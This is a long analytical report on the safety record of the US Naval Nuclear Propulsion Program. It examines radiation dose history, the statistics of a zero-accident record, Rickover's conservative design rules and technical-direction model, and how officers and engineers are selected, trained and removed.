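Radiation doses were much higher in the program's early years than the record of no reactor accidents suggests. In 1965 and 1966, there were 1,093 cases of someone receiving more than 5 rem in a year, nearly all of them in shipyards. Federal rules allowed this at the time because they limited the dose per quarter and over a lifetime, but not per year. Naval Reactors adopted a 5-rem annual limit in 1967, and the equivalent federal limit took effect only in 1994. Nobody in the program has received more than 5 rem in a year since 1969, or more than 2 rem since 1980.

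The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program also says that nobody has ever exceeded the federal lifetime limit, or the federal annual limit in force at the time. Both statements are compatible with the dose tables, but neither covers the quarterly limit of 3 rem, which thirty-seven people exceeded between 1959 and 1967. Most of their doses were between 3 and 4 rem, and the highest was 9.7 rem. The Energy Department's threshold for a formal accident investigation is 10 rem, so the programme can accurately report that it has never had a case requiring one.

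The effect of the office's choices on its figures is clearer in compensation claims. Its table lists 1,902 claims for radiation injury and 73 awards, all of which the Navy considers unjustified. In 2020 the office found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had given it incomplete data, and added 43 awards. In 2023 it stopped adding new veterans' claims because, it said, the department was making awards without scientific support. In 2025 alone veterans filed 1,640 claims and won 128, compared with the 73 awards the table lists for the programme's whole history.

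The office may well be right about the science. In 89 per cent of those 2025 awards, the veteran's lifetime dose was under 1 rem, and the highest was 6 rem. Several university studies of submariners and shipyard workers found no link between these doses and deaths from cancer, though one study of a smaller group found a slight rise in leukaemia as doses increased. The office also disclosed the excluded numbers in a footnote. But it has an interest in a low figure, and it decided which claims to count. Some outsiders have checked the dose data, but nobody outside the office approves how it presents the totals.

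### What zero accidents can prove

A record of no accidents in 7,600 reactor-years is consistent with a rate as high as about one accident per 2,500 reactor-years, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound. This assumes that each reactor has the same small chance *r* of an accident every year and that accidents happen independently. The chance of seeing none in *T* reactor-years is then e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 3/*T*. The true rate could be far lower, but we cannot tell from the count alone.

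With 97 reactors in service, one accident every 2,500 reactor-years would mean an accident about every 26 years. Few people would call that safe, yet a fleet with that accident rate would still have had a 5 per cent chance of having no accidents so far. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

| True accident rate | Accidents expected in 7,600 reactor-years | Chance of seeing none |
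|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 reactor-years | 7.6 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 3.0 | 5% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 | 93% |

The record is therefore good evidence against a high accident rate. Ølgaard estimated the rate for nuclear ships at around one per 1,000 reactor-years, and a fleet with that rate would have had only one chance in 2,000 of having no accidents. The comparison is loose because he counted some events that the Navy would not call reactor accidents, but the difference is large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. The evidence was much weaker when Rickover testified in 1979, because the Navy had only 1,800 reactor-years and the upper bound on the rate was about one accident per 600 reactor-years.

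The record is weaker evidence for distinguishing low accident rates from very low ones. A fleet that averages one accident every 10,000 reactor-years could easily have the same clean record as one that averages one every 100,000. The Navy would need about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident to establish the lower rate from its record alone, or some 3,000 years at the present pace.

Reactor-years are also the wrong unit for one kind of accident. Ølgaard noted that runaway chain reactions on Soviet submarines had all happened while the reactor was shut down, for example during refuelling, when workers disturbed the fuel or the control rods. That risk depends on how many times people load and start a core, which the Navy had done 457 times by the end of 2024. Zero accidents in 457 gives an upper bound of about one in 150 for each core. Most of the protection must come from procedures and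 design that the count cannot measure. The danger should also shrink, because the newest submarines never need refuelling.

The calculation treats all reactors as alike, although the Navy has built many designs. The *Virginia* class, its newest attack submarines in service, had accumulated only about 220 reactor-years by the end of 2024, based on the ships' commissioning dates. Taken alone, that clean record would be consistent with a rate as high as one accident in about 70 reactor-years. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, because the class builds on decades of earlier plants and the Navy tests its components. That confidence comes from engineering knowledge rather than the class's accident record. The next missile submarines, the *Columbia* class, will enter service with a new reactor core and no operating record.

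### The comparison with civilian reactors

American civilian nuclear power, with roughly 5,000 reactor-years of operation, is the obvious benchmark. Its best-known accident is Three Mile Island, where about half a core melted and some radioactive gas escaped. If the true civilian rate were one such accident per 5,000 reactor-years, a navy with the same rate would average about 1.5 accidents in 7,600 reactor-years and have none about one time in five. The Navy's record therefore suggests that it is safer than the civilian industry, but falls well short of proving it.

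Even this overstates the evidence, since it treats the civilian rate as known when it rests on a single event. A fairer test is to calculate how likely that event was to happen at a civilian plant if both fleets were equally risky. The fleets have about 12,600 reactor-years between them, and 40 per cent of those are civilian, so the chance was 40 per cent. If the partial melt at the Detroit Edison reactor in 1966 is also counted, the chance that both accidents would be civilian falls to about 16 per cent. However, the Detroit accident released little radioactivity and would probably not count as a reactor accident under the Navy's definition, so including it would mean judging the two fleets by different standards.

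Naval reactors also produce much less heat than civilian ones. According to the fact sheet that the US gave Japan, the largest naval reactors have less than a fifth of the power of a large civilian one. Those on aircraft carriers run at under 15 per cent of full power on average over the ship's life, whereas civilian plants normally run near full power. Together, these figures mean that a carrier reactor at its average output produces less than 3 per cent of the heat of a large civilian reactor at full power. The heat left over after a scram is lower in much the same proportion, and the crew can also use the sea as a last source of cooling. In port the reactor is usually off, and according to the fact sheet, the radioactivity that could escape from a moored warship is less than about 1 per cent of the amount in a typical civilian reactor.

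If naval reactors averaged 15 per cent of full power, 7,600 reactor-years would contain only about 1,100 years of full-power running. This adjustment is crude, since accidents can also happen at low power, but it does mean that physical conditions favour the Navy regardless of how well it manages its reactors.

Other differences work against the Navy. A ship's plant has to survive battle shock and rapid changes of power, and Rickover pointed out in 1979 that a ship has no electricity grid to take over if the plant stops. Its operators are also young, and the Navy regularly moves them to other jobs. These demands lead designers to use stronger equipment, which reduces the risk in peacetime, so it is hard to say whether the differences make accidents more or less likely overall. The Navy's lower radiation doses are also hard to compare with civilian ones. Civilian workers averaged about 0.06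 rem in 2024, against 0.007 in the naval shipyards, but civilian plants are far larger and are run much harder.

The record also cannot show which feature of the programme produced it. The double role, the careful choice of people, the cautious engineering and the modest demands on the reactors have all been present since the early years, so there is no period without one of them to use for comparison. The outcome has not varied either, because there have been no accidents. Rickover told the subcommittee in 1979 that no one aspect of his programme could be singled out as the key, because each element depended on the others. The record is consistent with his view, but it is also consistent with one or two of those elements being responsible for nearly all of the programme's safety.

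## Technical leadership and conservative design

Rickover refused to name a single key to his programme, but his account of it began with the people who made the decisions. They had to understand the engineering, and each had to answer personally for the result. If that explains the safety record, the office avoided accidents because its engineers could recognise a contractor's bad design and could not blame a committee if they accepted it. The office's combined mandate to build and regulate reactors would then matter less than the competence of the people who held it.

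### Technical direction

The Energy Department, which includes Naval Reactors, also enforced its own safety rules for decades at the plants where its contractors made nuclear weapons. In 1988 Congress created an outside body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, to oversee those plants. Congress exempted Naval Reactors from the board's oversight because it considered the office's safety record outstanding.

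Naval Reactors and the nuclear weapons programme, both in the Department of Energy, therefore had much the same combined mandate but very different reputations. In *An Assessment Concerning Safety at Defense Nuclear Facilities*, Crawford (1996), a member of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, blamed the weapons programme's shortage of technically qualified officials. The AEC's first chairman had wanted a small headquarters, so the laboratories and contractors did the technical work while officials managed contracts, budgets and administration. In 1987 a National Research Council committee found that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety concerns. The board's staff later discovered that workers at Pantex, the Texas plant that dismantles nuclear weapons, were changing procedures without the weapons laboratory's approval.

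Krahn named the two approaches in *Naval Reactors (NR)*, a paper that Crawford attached to his report. Under "management oversight", the Energy Department's approach, officials supervise the contractor and leave the engineering to the contractor's engineers. Under "technical direction", the Naval Reactors approach, government engineers set the standards, approve the detailed specifications and decide which of the contractor's recommendations to accept. To do this, they must be as good as the contractor's best people. Otherwise, Krahn argued, they would depend on the contractor's proposals and be unable to see the contractor's weaknesses or force it to correct them.

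The metal around the fuel, for example, has to resist hot water without absorbing the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Zirconium seemed to absorb too many until studies at Oak Ridge in 1947 traced the problem to an impurity, hafnium. According to Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, another division of the AEC took charge of buying pure zirconium, but the manufacturers were slow to produce it. In 1950 Rickover got permission for the Bettis laboratory to make the metal under his own supervision, and he invited outside bids only once the process worked. When the Navy Secretary asked Westinghouse, which ran Bettis, how it had managed this, the company answered that Rickover had made it do so.

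Officials who work this closely with contractors can start to see things their way. Rickover forbade his representatives to socialise with contractors, telling one, "You're not even to let your dogs get friendly with their dogs".

Many people in the laboratories disliked technical direction. Crawford reported their objections that it stifled initiative, wasted money and let less able officials question experts. He answered that the weapons programme's good reputation owed a lot to secrecy, which had kept its fires and other failures from the public. Crawford and Krahn were not neutral, since Crawford had worked at Naval Reactors from 1950 to 1963 and Krahn from 1979 to 1983, but the National Research Council's criticism did not depend on them. A more serious problem with the comparison is that the weapons plants did more varied work, with plutonium and explosives in ageing buildings, so even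 with better officials they might have had a worse record than Naval Reactors.

### One person to answer for it

In his 1979 testimony, Rickover described the organisation he had worked to avoid, in which one person would be in charge of naval reactors in the Navy, another would be in charge of them in the AEC, and different people would handle research, construction, training and repair. He compared such arrangements to Thomas Nast's cartoon of the Tweed Ring, the corrupt politicians who ran New York, in which the men stand in a circle and each points at his neighbour. To avoid this, Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, and every later director has also held a double post.

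This seems to conflict with the office's habit of involving several people in every decision, including the rule of concurrence. When valves corroded, Yang writes, Rickover held four people responsible: the engineer for valves and pipes, the safety engineer, the submarine's project officer and the officer overseeing the site. But each had to answer for the whole problem, so an engineer could not escape blame by showing that a colleague had also missed the fault.

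Rickover also thought that responsibility could distort judgement, because people who have spent years on a project feel that they own it and hope the evidence against it will turn out to be wrong. He told the subcommittee that the person in charge must "face the facts", make the necessary changes despite the cost and delay, and set an example for subordinates.

In September 1954, a steam pipe burst during tests on the nearly finished *Nautilus*. Inspectors found that the pipe was a rolled and welded type normally used for handrails, when it should have been seamless. Rickover had thousands of feet of installed piping torn out and replaced, and the crew still started the reactor on 30 December. In the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), a submariner who had worked with Rickover since the 1940s wrote that he would rip out finished work on "mere suspicion".

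The same authority let Rickover overrule his staff's caution. In 1953 they planned to run the land-based prototype at full power for 48 hours. Rickover extended the run to 96 hours, long enough for a submarine to cross the Atlantic, because he wanted to show the Navy that the plant was "not a toy". His staff objected strongly, but he said he would take full responsibility. The run succeeded, though that does not prove the staff were wrong to object. Because one person was answerable for everything, the programme depended on his judgement about when to stop.

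### The design rules

Rickover called his engineering "conservative", meaning that it left a margin for things nobody had foreseen. He argued that designers must build in this margin from the start, because otherwise they have to add equipment to compensate, and each addition makes the plant more complicated and gives it another way to fail.

The first rule he gave the subcommittee was to use ordinary, highly purified water as the coolant. Industry had long experience with water, and the radioactivity it picks up in a reactor fades quickly. He also preferred metals that engineers had already used for a similar purpose, and metals that did not need special care in manufacture, because a supplier might not take that care.

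Designers also had to plan for the worst credible conditions, rather than average or probable ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fuel element could run 10 per cent hotter than planned for each of three separate reasons. An engineer using statistics would reason that all three are unlikely to be at their worst together, and might allow a margin of about 17 per cent, the square root of the sum of the squares. An engineer following Rickover's rule would assume that they do coincide and allow 33 per cent (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1). The larger margin makes the reactor safer if the engineer has misjudged the odds, but also bigger and heavier for the same power.

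Redundancy meant that the failure of one part should neither damage the reactor nor shut down the plant. For example, in an exercise Krahn describes, the office's new engineers had to design a reactor that would shut down safely even with one control rod stuck out of the core.

Rickover also wanted a plant that could handle expected changes in power without immediate action by the operators. The water in the core helps because it slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. If the core gets too hot, the water expands, fewer neutrons slow down and the power falls. If the ship speeds up, its turbines draw more heat, the water comes back cooler and denser, and the power rises. The reactor therefore follows the ship's demand largely by itself, which gives the crew time to think.

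He used this stability to keep the controls simple. The plants relied mainly on operators instead of automatic systems, so this approach made sense only if the operators were very good. He also put more effort into preventing accidents than into equipment for coping with them. This carried a risk, because a programme that has never had an accident has little experience of whether its emergency systems work.

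The last of the main rules was to build a prototype on land first. Rickover insisted that the Idaho plant match the submarine's, down to the cramped control space, so that engineers could test it under the conditions the ship would meet. In practice, work on the prototype and the ship overlapped. Workers laid the keel of the *Nautilus* in June 1952, almost a year before the prototype reached full power, and Hewlett and Duncan credit this overlap with getting the ship to sea so soon. The prototype could still reveal a fault before the crew met it at sea, but by then the fault might have been expensive to correct.

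Rickover had an interest in presenting his methods well so soon after Three Mile Island, and outsiders cannot compare his rules with the designs, which are secret. Hewlett and Duncan, who saw the files, thought most of the rules were simply good engineering and that Rickover was unusual in how strictly he applied them.

### A hundred tons of shielding

The rules added weight, and people often pressed Rickover to save some by thinning the shielding that protects the crew from the reactor's radiation. He told the subcommittee that removing 100 tons from a typical submarine would make it only 2 per cent lighter but would raise the crew's exposure tenfold. If drag grows with the hull's surface area and the square of the speed, the same engine would drive the lighter ship less than half a per cent faster, or about a tenth of a knot at 25 knots.

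The thinner shield would probably have been legal. In 1978 the average crew member on a nuclear ship received about a tenth of a rem. Ten times that would still have been only a fifth of the programme's own annual limit of 5 rem, although crew members with the highest doses might have exceeded the limit. A regulator who only enforced the limit would have had little reason to object to the lighter ship. Rickover refused because he wanted exposure "as low as I can reasonably obtain". Yang traces this policy to the early designs, when Rickover consulted the geneticist Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations.

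This is some of the best evidence for letting a builder set the safety rules. The office knew how much the shielding weighed and how well it protected the crew, so it could do better than the law required. But a different director with the same knowledge and power could have removed the 100 tons.

### Why the *Seawolf* lost its sodium

The office developed a second type of reactor alongside the water-cooled one, in case the first failed. General Electric's Knolls laboratory built it for the submarine *Seawolf*, with liquid sodium as the coolant. Sodium carries heat well and stays liquid at high temperatures without high pressure, so it could produce hotter steam and make the engine more efficient. But sodium reacts violently with water, and only a metal wall would separate the two in the steam generators.

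Knolls gave the steam generators double-walled tubes and put mercury between the walls. Mercury in the sodium, or steam in the mercury, would reveal a leak before the sodium and water met. The land prototype started up in the spring of 1955, two years after the water-cooled one, and ran well at first. In July engineers found traces of mercury in the sodium. By the end of the summer, both superheaters, which heat the steam further, had also leaked. The laboratory did not get the whole plant running again until January 1956.

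By then workers were already fitting the same kind of plant into the *Seawolf*. On its first full-power run, in August 1956, the fluid between the walls, now an alloy of sodium and potassium, leaked and helped crack the steam pipes. The crew could still run the plant at reduced power by bypassing the superheaters. But in November, three months before the ship's first sea trials, Rickover told the AEC he would replace the reactor with a water-cooled one. He called sodium plants "expensive to build, complex to operate", and said even a small fault could shut one down for a long time. Sodium also stays dangerously radioactive for days after a reactor stops, which delays repairs.

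Rickover gave up on the sodium reactor, which his office had spent years developing, before its ship had gone to sea. The decision was easier because he had an alternative; Hewlett and Duncan point out that if the *Nautilus* had failed, the office would have had to make the sodium plant work. Atomic Insights' *Letter from the Editor* credits Rickover with choosing a design and sticking to it, unlike the Air Force in its failed attempt to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, but he did so only after funding two designs until he could see which was better.

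### Is it the reactor?

Naval Reactors' clean record may owe more to its reactors than to its people, and a less impressive organisation might have done as well with the same reactors. Naval reactors are smaller than civilian ones and used more lightly, they share one kind of coolant, and they tend to correct their own changes in power. The Navy has also reused its designs. Hewlett and Duncan's list of ships shows one Westinghouse reactor, the S5W, in at least 45 submarines ordered between 1956 and 1962. When engineers found a fault on one ship, they could correct it on all the others with the same design, and each crew's experience helped the rest.

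Water cooling alone does not make a reactor safe, since the reactor that melted at Three Mile Island was also a pressurized-water type. Reusing one design has its own risk, because an unnoticed flaw would affect every ship with that reactor. A fleet of identical plants is safer only if somebody finds faults quickly and makes every yard correct them.

Naval Reactors chose its conservative design itself, and then had to defend it against people who wanted something lighter. Rickover said in 1979 that he had reviewed many proposals for smaller and cheaper reactors, and that all of them gave up sound engineering for better performance on paper.

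One of these disputes lasted more than three years. In 1955 Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic business, proposed that the company join a firm of naval architects and a shipyard to study lighter reactors for surface ships. He wanted General Electric to direct the study without Rickover's control. Rickover objected that the proposal had no engineering idea behind it, but Admiral Albert Mumma, the head of the Bureau of Ships, approved it anyway. In July 1957 the companies recommended a gas-cooled reactor, a type Rickover's office had already studied and rejected. His engineers soon disproved the claim that it would save much weight, but he could not end the project until late 1958.

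Hewlett and Duncan think that Rickover's technical judgement was probably right, but they take seriously Mumma's worry that if one group decides every question about reactors, the Navy cannot know whether the group rejects an idea because it is bad or because it came from somebody else. Rickover had a stake in the answer, since the proposal also threatened his control over Knolls, and his complete certainty did not reassure anyone. Some critics have argued that his influence held back better types of reactor. In 1974, Hewlett and Duncan thought it was too early to say.

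The reactor and the organisation are not really competing explanations, because the organisation produced the reactor and kept it conservative. This supports the case for technical leadership more than the case for a combined mandate, because a separate regulator with good engineers could also have refused a gas-cooled ship. But a separate regulator could not have ordered the development of a water-cooled one, or paid for a second design in case the first failed. The office's experience is also a less useful guide for a technology that has no equally forgiving design to choose.

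### What Rickover cost

Rickover was accountable for the whole programme for 33 years. Between 1947 and 1962 the Navy had nine civilian secretaries and the Bureau of Ships had six chiefs. Officers on three-year postings found it hard to argue with a man who had been there from the beginning. In 1979 about a quarter of his headquarters engineers had been in the programme for more than twenty years. Rickover thought nobody could master nuclear engineering in a normal Navy posting, and some of his officers gave up their naval careers to stay.

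Williams, who calls Rickover a personal hero, concedes that he was "widely despised within the Navy and the defense industry". In 1953 his fellow officers passed him over for promotion to admiral, which would have forced him to retire before the *Nautilus* was finished. The Senate held up the Navy's whole list of new admirals until the Navy Secretary ordered a special board, which promoted him. The foreword to Duncan's book says Rickover ruled contractors and subordinates by fear. Rickover's relations with Westinghouse's staff at Bettis broke down so badly that he sent both sides away together, for as long as it took, to talk out their differences in meetings they called "Quaker meetings".

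Fear can be dangerous in a safety programme because frightened people hide mistakes. Hewlett and Duncan give a more favourable picture of headquarters, where senior engineers argued with Rickover and won or lost on the merits. The foreword, though admiring, says that anyone who forgot who was in charge was likely to lose their job. Both accounts may be right if Rickover welcomed technical arguments but punished challenges to his authority.

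Rickover's unpopularity may have made the reactors safer. According to the foreword, he knew that his enemies would use any serious accident, even one that other industries would consider ordinary, as an excuse to get rid of him. But he also stayed too long. The foreword says that he blocked every potential successor and ignored his own decline, and he was 82 when the Reagan administration made him leave.

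### The record since 1982

Other people had to arrange Rickover's succession, and in the autumn of 1981 the Navy's senior officer gave that task to Admiral James Watkins, who had worked for Rickover in the 1960s. In a speech printed in the Naval Submarine League's *In Honor of Admiral Hyman George Rickover* (1998), Watkins recalled drafting the necessary orders with William Wegner, another veteran of the office. They consulted Rickover's allies in Congress, but there was no time to pass a law, so they relied on the executive order that Reagan signed. Rickover refused to discuss it because that would have looked like consent to his removal. He attacked the administration so fiercely that, Watkins said, it was ready to sign almost anything to get the matter over with.

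The new director, Admiral Kinnaird McKee, had a different background from Rickover's. He had trained in nuclear power and commanded a nuclear submarine, but the Naval Reactors Historical Association records only two years, from 1964 to 1966, in the AEC's naval reactors division. He had since run the Naval Academy and commanded the Third Fleet, according to the Naval Historical Foundation (2022). If the programme had depended on having a director like Rickover, it would have been in trouble under McKee. Speaking at the office's fiftieth anniversary in 1998, Watkins said the change had caused "not an organizational ripple". Most of his audience had worked there, but the accident record supports him.

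Most of that record came under Rickover's successors. He was responsible for 153 reactors in 1979, so the 1,800 reactor-years he reported then had probably grown to about 2,200 by the time he retired. The other roughly 5,400, about 70 per cent, have come since. Those later years alone put the upper bound on the accident rate at about one in 1,800 reactor-years, lower than the Navy could have shown in Rickover's time. White House budget officials gave the programme their top rating, "Effective", in 2005, according to *Detailed Information on the National Nuclear Security Administration*, though they were judging its management more than its safety.

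The later record shows that the office could run without Rickover, but his successors still had the water-cooled reactor, the written standards and a staff he had chosen. It is weaker evidence that the office could have managed without these. If the critic of Milton Shaw's work at the AEC is right, Rickover's methods did not always work well outside the office, even in his lifetime. The faked chemistry logs on the *Hampton* and the cheating at Charleston both came to light more than twenty years after he left. Standards may have slipped, or similar misconduct may have gone undetected in his day.

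Rickover's personal influence must now be nearly gone. An officer he accepted at 22, in his last full year as director, would be about 67 today. The people who run the programme's reactors in 2026 joined under later directors and have had to learn his standards from others.

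## How people are selected, trained and removed

The office passes on its standards mainly by controlling who joins the programme, what they learn and whether they stay. Krahn thought these practices arguably mattered more to its success than better-known habits such as attention to detail. They are especially important in an office that judges its own designs, because it depends on its own staff to notice when a design is wrong.

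### Grades, then interviews

The first nuclear submarine officers were experienced submariners who had graduated in the top half of their classes. The fleet soon needed more officers than the submarine force could supply, so from 1960 the programme also took top students straight from the Naval Academy and civilian colleges. Krahn sums up this approach with the maxim "get 'em young and train 'em right". By 1979 more than 95 per cent of new officers came directly from college.

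Officers need a college degree that includes mathematics and science. Candidates for headquarters had to be in the top tenth of their class at a well-regarded school. Enlisted sailors, who operate and repair most of the equipment, need a high school diploma and good scores on aptitude tests. The programme also considers character. In 1979 a serious offence ruled a candidate out, and a string of traffic violations could too.

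Every officer and headquarters engineer then faces interviews. When NASA studied the office in 2003, at least two senior engineers interviewed each candidate for the fleet, and three senior staff interviewed each candidate for headquarters. The director then interviewed every candidate and made the final decision.

The interviewers come from different parts of the office and have no fixed list of questions. They see the candidate's grades and class rank beforehand, and may ask the candidate to solve a calculus problem or explain a principle of thermodynamics. They also ask about hobbies and world affairs. According to Krahn, they value intelligence, forcefulness and common sense most. Forcefulness matters even in a new graduate because the office needs people who will tell an experienced contractor that a design is not good enough.

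Many senior naval officers wanted Rickover to replace the interviews with academic standards, admit anyone who met them and let the course weed out those who could not cope. He refused, and gave the House subcommittee two reasons. First, interviews could identify people with good grades who would fail the course, and training them wasted money. He added that college grades had lost much of their meaning over the previous fifteen years. His more basic reason was that some candidates could pass the course and still be unfit to take charge of a reactor at sea. If he could not convince himself that an officer would learn to act responsibly under trying conditions, he turned the officer down.

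The published figures are not enough to settle the first point. In 1979 about 12 per cent of officers failed the year of training, against about 20 per cent of enlisted sailors, who did not go through the same interviews. Krahn credits selection and interviewing for most of the difference, but the officers were also college graduates. The second point is even harder to test, because nobody the director rejects runs a naval reactor. The programme relies on one person's judgement, and candidates have no written criteria to appeal to.

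### One officer's path to command

An officer who passes the interviews starts at Nuclear Power School in Charleston, with 24 weeks of graduate-level courses in subjects such as reactor dynamics, electrical engineering and chemistry. The school teaches why each procedure works as well as how to follow it, because a submarine crew keeping radio silence cannot ask headquarters for help. In 1979 students had about 700 hours of classes and a long examination every ten days or so, with no multiple-choice questions. Those with low grades had to record their study hours, and those who kept failing went before an academic board. The director personally approved the removal of any officer, which Krahn explains let the director find out whether the person or the system had failed.

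Headquarters engineers approve the curriculum. Rickover wanted the people who designed a plant to help decide what its operators learned, and feared that anyone else might lower the standards without understanding the consequences. A practical advantage of the combined mandate is that when a ship's report shows sailors repeating a mistake, the same office can change the training, the procedure or the equipment.

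The officer then spends another 24 weeks on a working reactor, either at a land-based prototype in New York or on a moored training ship in Charleston. Rickover testified that students at this stage traced each pipe and cable by hand and learned about 60 systems. Officers also practised the enlisted sailors' jobs, which at one site took up 70 per cent of their training watches. Each student collected about a thousand signatures from instructors, each certifying a separate piece of knowledge or skill.

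To qualify, an officer had to run the plant for a full watch in front of three examiners, one of them from the local Naval Reactors field office. The examiners graded the watch independently, and all three had to give it a passing grade. The officer then took an eight-hour written exam and went before an oral board, where a failing grade from any one member meant failure. The contractor who managed the plant also had to be willing to take responsibility for its safety with that officer in charge.

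Rickover would not train beginners on simulators because he thought they would come to expect that mistakes had no consequences. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, trainees now also practise on simulators, including large replicas of submarine engine rooms, but all must still qualify on a working reactor before their first posting at sea.

Aboard ship, the officer has to qualify again from the beginning, which took three to six months in 1979. An officer who supervised the plant had to stand at least two four-hour watches a month to stay qualified, and anyone who had not stood a particular watch for six months had to requalify completely. Everyone requalified every two years, because knowledge fades even in people who do the job every day.

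After at least two years on a nuclear ship, the officer could go to headquarters for the engineer examination. In 1979 it had seven and a half hours of written questions and three oral interviews, spread over two days. Candidates had to pass every part, and those who failed one part usually got a second chance but had to repeat the whole examination. Every officer must still pass a headquarters examination, and Krahn writes that those who do not qualify in time leave the programme for good.

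Officers chosen to command a nuclear ship return to headquarters for a course of about three months. Senior engineers teach it, and the director decides who passes. By the end of it, the office has judged a future captain at the first interview, on the training reactor, in the engineer examination and on this course. A separate regulator could license captains in much the same way, but it would have less say over how the Navy chose and taught them.

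Misconduct can also end a career in the programme. Someone who had tried marijuana a few times before enlisting could get a waiver if Naval Reactors agreed. Anyone who used an illegal drug after joining the service permanently lost their nuclear job, however well they performed afterwards. The Navy reviewed every disciplinary offence, civilian or military, to decide whether the person could continue.

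More than 158,000 people had qualified as operators by the end of 2024, up from about 107,000 in mid-2003, an average of about 2,400 a year. The schools were training about 3,000 students a year in 2003, so roughly a fifth may have been dropping out or failing. This estimate is rough because the number of students may have changed since then and the later total includes civilians.

### Engineers at headquarters

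During their first six months, new engineers at headquarters take an introductory course with homework and tests. They then spend six months at a graduate school run by the Bettis laboratory, where working engineers teach most of the classes and each student designs a reactor. After that, they work shifts at a prototype reactor for three weeks and spend two weeks at a shipyard.

An engineer who does well receives signature authority, the right to approve proposals on behalf of the office. Higher levels of authority cover more important decisions. A signature can change a ship's equipment or its crew's procedures, so senior engineers first question their juniors on how their decisions would affect the fleet. An engineer who wants to lead a field office must spend another year or two there as an assistant, pass examinations on that site and get the current head's endorsement.

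Engineers commit to the programme for five years. Their managers then review their work and offer the best of them permanent careers as naval officers or civilians. Krahn describes the first posting as a trial period. The office helps people who struggle later, and then moves them to a job they can do or removes them.

### Living with the decision

Staffing the office this way gives it the competence it needs for technical direction. Headquarters engineers have studied the same subjects as the contractor's engineers, designed a reactor themselves and seen how a shipyard works, so they can find mistakes in the contractor's analysis.

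Long careers also make it harder to leave a problem for a successor. NASA found that engineers at Naval Reactors have to treat their recommendations and approvals as their own responsibility for the rest of their careers. A *Virginia*-class reactor should last the ship's planned life of 33 years without refuelling, so an engineer who approves a part for it at 30 could still be answering questions about that part at 60.

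The office also tries to preserve the reasons for its decisions after staff leave. Engineers write "Why?" documents that explain past technical choices, and in 2003 one of the laboratories planned to film lectures by experts close to retirement. Such records can help a newcomer who wants to relax an old requirement find out what it was meant to prevent.

Owning the same work for a long time can also make people possessive, which Rickover warned against, and an engineer who has spent a whole career in one office may hesitate to embarrass the colleagues who approved the work. The programme therefore needs people to disagree early, before they have much to defend.

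### Learning from the *Challenger*

Since 1996 the Knolls laboratory has taught a three-hour seminar on the *Challenger* accident of January 1986, in which a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed and the space shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. By May 2003 the laboratory had held 143 sessions for more than 5,000 people in the naval programme. Fifteen senior NASA managers attended that month's session, three months after the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*.

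The seminar begins with the engineering of the seal and the events before the launch. An open discussion follows, based partly on Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a sociologist's account of how NASA came to accept a known fault. The instructors stress that managers must seek out minority opinions and, if nobody disagrees, make sure that someone still examines the issue critically.

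Rickover had a stricter version of the same idea. He wanted his staff to be able to argue forcefully for opposing views as well as their own, and to put important issues in writing, because weaknesses that people miss in conversation become obvious on paper. The required dissents in the office's decision process put this into practice. Attendance figures cannot show whether the seminar makes a junior engineer more likely to object when the director wants to proceed.

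### What researchers conclude

Scholars call an organisation high-reliability if it works with dangerous technology and cannot tolerate many kinds of error. In a 1995 article on nuclear submarines, *Culture and High Reliability Organizations*, Bierly and Spender argued, partly from personal experience, that culture "interacts with and supports formal structure and thereby produces high reliability" (quoted by the podcast Talking About Organizations). They credited Rickover with instilling that culture. On this account, examinations and procedures work because people believe in them and follow them even when no inspector is watching.

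The argument is plausible, and the forged chemistry logs on the *Hampton* show what happens when the belief fails. But a single successful organisation cannot show how much of its reliability comes from culture. Bierly, Gallagher and Spender (2008), in *Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations*, compared American and Russian attack submarines from 1970 to 2000 and pointed to a more technical factor, the US Navy's "platform strategy", which let it introduce new equipment in modules. The modular approach matters because high-reliability organisations have to improve without upsetting the routines that keep them safe.

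Research on aircraft carriers supports the care the programme takes with junior people. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, a study of two nuclear-powered carriers, found that even men at the lowest levels could make important decisions. Good judgement among senior officers is little help if a junior operator at a control panel does not recognise a problem.

Another study of carriers casts doubt on the value of long experience. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, in a passage reproduced by the blog Remembered Sky, noted that electric utilities and air traffic controllers emphasise stable teams and cumulative experience, yet carriers perform very well with young crews, and about half of their officers leave each year. The ships Naval Reactors supervises have similar turnover, so the safety of their reactors cannot depend on keeping the same crews for decades. Long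 careers probably matter more at headquarters, because a poorly chosen metal may take twenty years to crack, while a mistake on a flight deck is usually obvious at once.

### Pressure, turnover and a closed group

The training is exhausting. In 1979 students at the prototype began with twelve-hour days on site, five days a week, then moved to rotating eight-hour shifts with extra hours of work afterwards. This schedule prepares them to run a reactor in the middle of the night, but tired people may learn less and make more mistakes. Failing an examination can end a career, which also gives people a reason to cheat, as the instructors' exam scandal in Charleston showed.

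The Navy also has to keep the people it trains. Rickover told the subcommittee that nearly all the Navy's nuclear jobs were at sea. He wanted nuclear-trained sailors to be able to fill ordinary Navy jobs too, because otherwise they would get too little time ashore and more would leave. The Navy now offers entry bonuses and special pay, and tells recruits that employers will seek them out. Many nuclear-trained sailors have gone on to work at civilian nuclear plants, including the operators on duty at Three Mile Island when its core melted.

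A shortage of people would strain the combined mandate, because the office that examines operators must also help the Navy keep its ships at sea. When the programme expanded and more enlisted trainees began to fail, the office made the entry requirements stricter. That was reassuring, but the Navy still had plenty of high school graduates to recruit from, and a director short of experienced engineers would have fewer options.

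By the 1960s, Krahn writes, headquarters avoided hiring experienced people from outside and trained its own replacements. This protects its standards from newcomers with looser habits, but it also means that interviewers once passed the same kind of interview and may favour candidates who resemble them. Few of their colleagues have seen another organisation do the work differently.

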